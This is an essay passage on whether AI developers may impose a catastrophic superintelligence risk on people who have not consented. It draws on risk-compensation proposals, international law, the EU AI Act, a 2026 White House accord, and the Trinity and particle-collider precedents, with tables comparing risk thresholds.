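Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the risk whether or not she consented. They think fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They propose a more general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for being exposed to risk, especially if nobody could compensate them after the harm. But they warn that charging innovators for the risks they impose on others,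 without rewarding them for the benefits, could discourage useful experiments.

Paying people in advance for a 10% risk of death looks impossible. At the earlier rate of $10 for each one-in-a-million chance, each person would receive $1 million. The total would be $8 quadrillion, roughly 70 times what the world produces in a year. Most people would also demand a higher rate for such a large risk. Developers can realistically offer only a share of the benefits if superintelligence succeeds. Such a promise would make the gamble fairer to the girl, particularly if she could enforce it, but she still wouldn't have agreed to the gamble.

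### If every technology imposes risk

If introducing cars, antibiotics or electricity had required everyone's agreement, we would have none of them. This is the paralysis problem again, and it means a reasonable critic can't demand individual consent for every risk. The closest precedent for AI is fossil fuels, which endanger people around the world who never agreed to the emissions and may have gained little from them. But many people regard this as an injustice for which the emitters owe compensation, so it does little to justify imposing another global risk.

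The size of the risk matters too. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the average person has a 0.15% chance of dying in one over a decade. Hubinger's estimate for AI is nearly 70 times as high. Roads also have a long safety record, and nearly everyone uses them. Axios notes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Its reporters imagine Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Unlike people exposed to the risk from AI, those passengers could refuse to fly on it.

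### Can one government give permission?

Democracies seldom ask each citizen to approve a dangerous project. Citizens elect a government to decide for them, and a company that obeys the law can reasonably say that it has no right to overrule elected officials. This is probably the best answer to someone who demands unanimous consent, because a collective decision has to bind people who disagree with it.

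The American government, however, has mostly permitted the development of superintelligence by not prohibiting it. A legislature that has never voted on a risk hasn't clearly decided that the benefits justify it. And even if Congress did vote, it would represent only about 4% of the world's population. The girl in Azerbaijan can't vote in American elections, and American officials have no duty to represent her.

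International law gives some support to her complaint. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. It ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious damage of this kind in another. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, published draft articles that extended this idea to risks. Under the articles, a state should assess a hazardous activity before authorising it, notify the states likely to be affected, and consult them about a fair balance of interests. But the articles aren't a binding treaty, and they don't give the other states a veto.

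By this standard, one state's permission isn't enough, although one state's objection isn't decisive. An American ban would also affect foreigners, who might lose cures that superintelligence could have found. But a ban leaves them as they were, whereas letting a company build superintelligence may get them killed. That seems a good reason to require more agreement for permission than for a ban.

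### Public buy-in, regulation and outside audits

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

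Scientists can help establish how large the risk is, but they have no special authority to decide whether other people should bear it, so public buy-in is a separate condition. The statement leaves open how to measure buy-in and whether the public means one country or the whole world. Polling figures in the discussion of *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) suggest that developers don't have it yet. In a poll of American adults, about 64% wanted superhuman AI to wait until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, though its results may not hold elsewhere. Tens of thousands of signatures show that many people object, but not what the other 8 billion would accept. Even if a majority approved in a well-run referendum, they would be deciding on behalf of a minority that hadn't consented.

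The European Union's AI Act has more legal force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elected governments and an elected parliament passed the Act, so it gives about 450 million Europeans some representation.

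But the Act mainly provides oversight. The Commission can check how a company manages the risk from a model, but neither the Commission nor voters had to approve the attempt to build superintelligence. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and under that code each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market. And removing a dangerous model from the European market wouldn't protect Europeans if the company kept running it in California.

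The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker still. It commits OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI to what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team to check those controls
- an independent external auditor
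- an independent committee of the board

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that governments may later make the measures law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

In December the companies agreed to form internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

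The White House accord can't count as the public's permission to build superintelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, so the signatories didn't agree on terms for taking the risk of building superintelligence. A good auditor can tell the public whether a company's controls work, which could lower the risk and would better inform any later decision about it. But an auditor hired by the company has no authority to accept the remaining risk for anyone else.

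### The Trinity test and particle colliders

Scientists have twice had to consider whether an experiment might destroy the world. During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, had told her he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. By her account, it was slightly lower. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in New Mexico in July 1945. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later denied that there had been any such probability and said the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible.

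If Buck's account is accurate, the limit was very strict for people who feared a German bomb. Compton wrote in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He thus rejected the defence that rivals would build the bomb anyway. But a few officials and scientists made the decision in secret, so Trinity is a poor model of legitimate authority.

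The second case was more open. In 1999, the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York asked four physicists to review several disaster scenarios for a new particle collider before it started running. In one, a collision would produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might turn all the matter on Earth into matter like itself. The reviewers found strong theoretical reasons to rule this out. They also argued that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used similar evidence to calculate that the risk was below 2 in 100 million.

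The physicist Adrian Kent criticised this reasoning in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). Kent thought that some physicists had been reassured by the upper limits that astronomical evidence placed on the risk, without multiplying them by the number of people who could die, though he didn't claim that the collider was dangerous. A chance of 2 in 100 million of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 deaths on average. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with existing radiation policy, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 10 billion a year, even without counting future generations.

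| Case | Chance of killing everyone | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity, Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | about 7,000 |
| Collider, reviewers' most conservative limit from astronomical evidence | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Collider, limit calculated by Dar and colleagues | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Kent's limit based on radiation policy | 1 in 10 billion a year | 0.6 a year |
| AI, Hubinger's estimate | over 10% in a decade | over 800 million |

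The collider figures are upper limits on a risk that may well have been zero, while Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate of the risk itself. Even so, that estimate is more than 30,000 times Compton's reported limit. The physicists could also explain why they expected no disaster, whereas Hubinger said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Kent recommended that people agree on how much risk is acceptable well before a risky experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment join the debate. AI developers could follow this advice now. Neither precedent supports a right to impose a substantial risk without asking anyone, since the physicists who went ahead believed the risk was tiny or nonexistent.

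### What each attitude to risk would require

Suppose a developer can either launch a superintelligence that has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately, or never launch it. People have 40 years left on average. The table shows how many extra years survivors would have to gain for the launch to be the better choice under each attitude to risk. The calculations assume these lifespans are certain and use the risk functions, groups and weights from the reactor example.

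| Attitude | Extra years needed |
|---|---|
| A bold developer's own, $r(p)=\sqrt{p}$ | 2.2 |
| Risk neutrality | 4.4 |
| Pettigrew's weighted average | 6.9 |
| Most cautious reasonable attitude, taken as $p^{2.5}$ | 12.1 |

The permissive view requires only that the developer's own attitude to risk be rational. Musk said in July 2025 that even if AI didn't turn out well, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", according to Axios. He is entitled to take that view of his own life, but it would be a poor justification to give a parent in Azerbaijan for putting them at risk.

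Deference doesn't give a single figure. A developer would first have to find out what risk people around the world would accept, and many might refuse at any of these figures. If everyone refused, deferring to them would mean not launching. Otherwise the developer would need a rule for combining people's attitudes, such as Pettigrew's average, and would have to defend the rule's weights to the people it overrode.

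All four figures are small compared with the centuries of extra life that Bostrom considers. If those centuries are realistic, even the cautious default permits the launch when the only alternative is never launching. But a developer can usually wait. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of people die each year, so a year's delay improves an average person's chance of surviving until after a successful launch only if it lowers the risk from 10% to below about 7.7%. As in Bostrom's timing model, all four attitudes lead to nearly the same answer. A developer with any of them therefore owes people evidence of how quickly safety work is reducing the risk. A risk-neutral developer who also counts future generations should wait even if the risk would fall by much less.

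No number of extra years would be enough for someone who thinks a risk like this requires consent. Under Hansson's exchange view, developers would have to show that the people exposed belong to a fair system that works to their advantage. Under Smith's account, they would need safeguards strong enough that a disaster would require special explanation. Developers would have to stop if everyone had to actually consent, but if representatives could consent for them, developers could continue once governments that speak for most of the people exposed had agreed on a limit and independent experts had found that the risk was below it.
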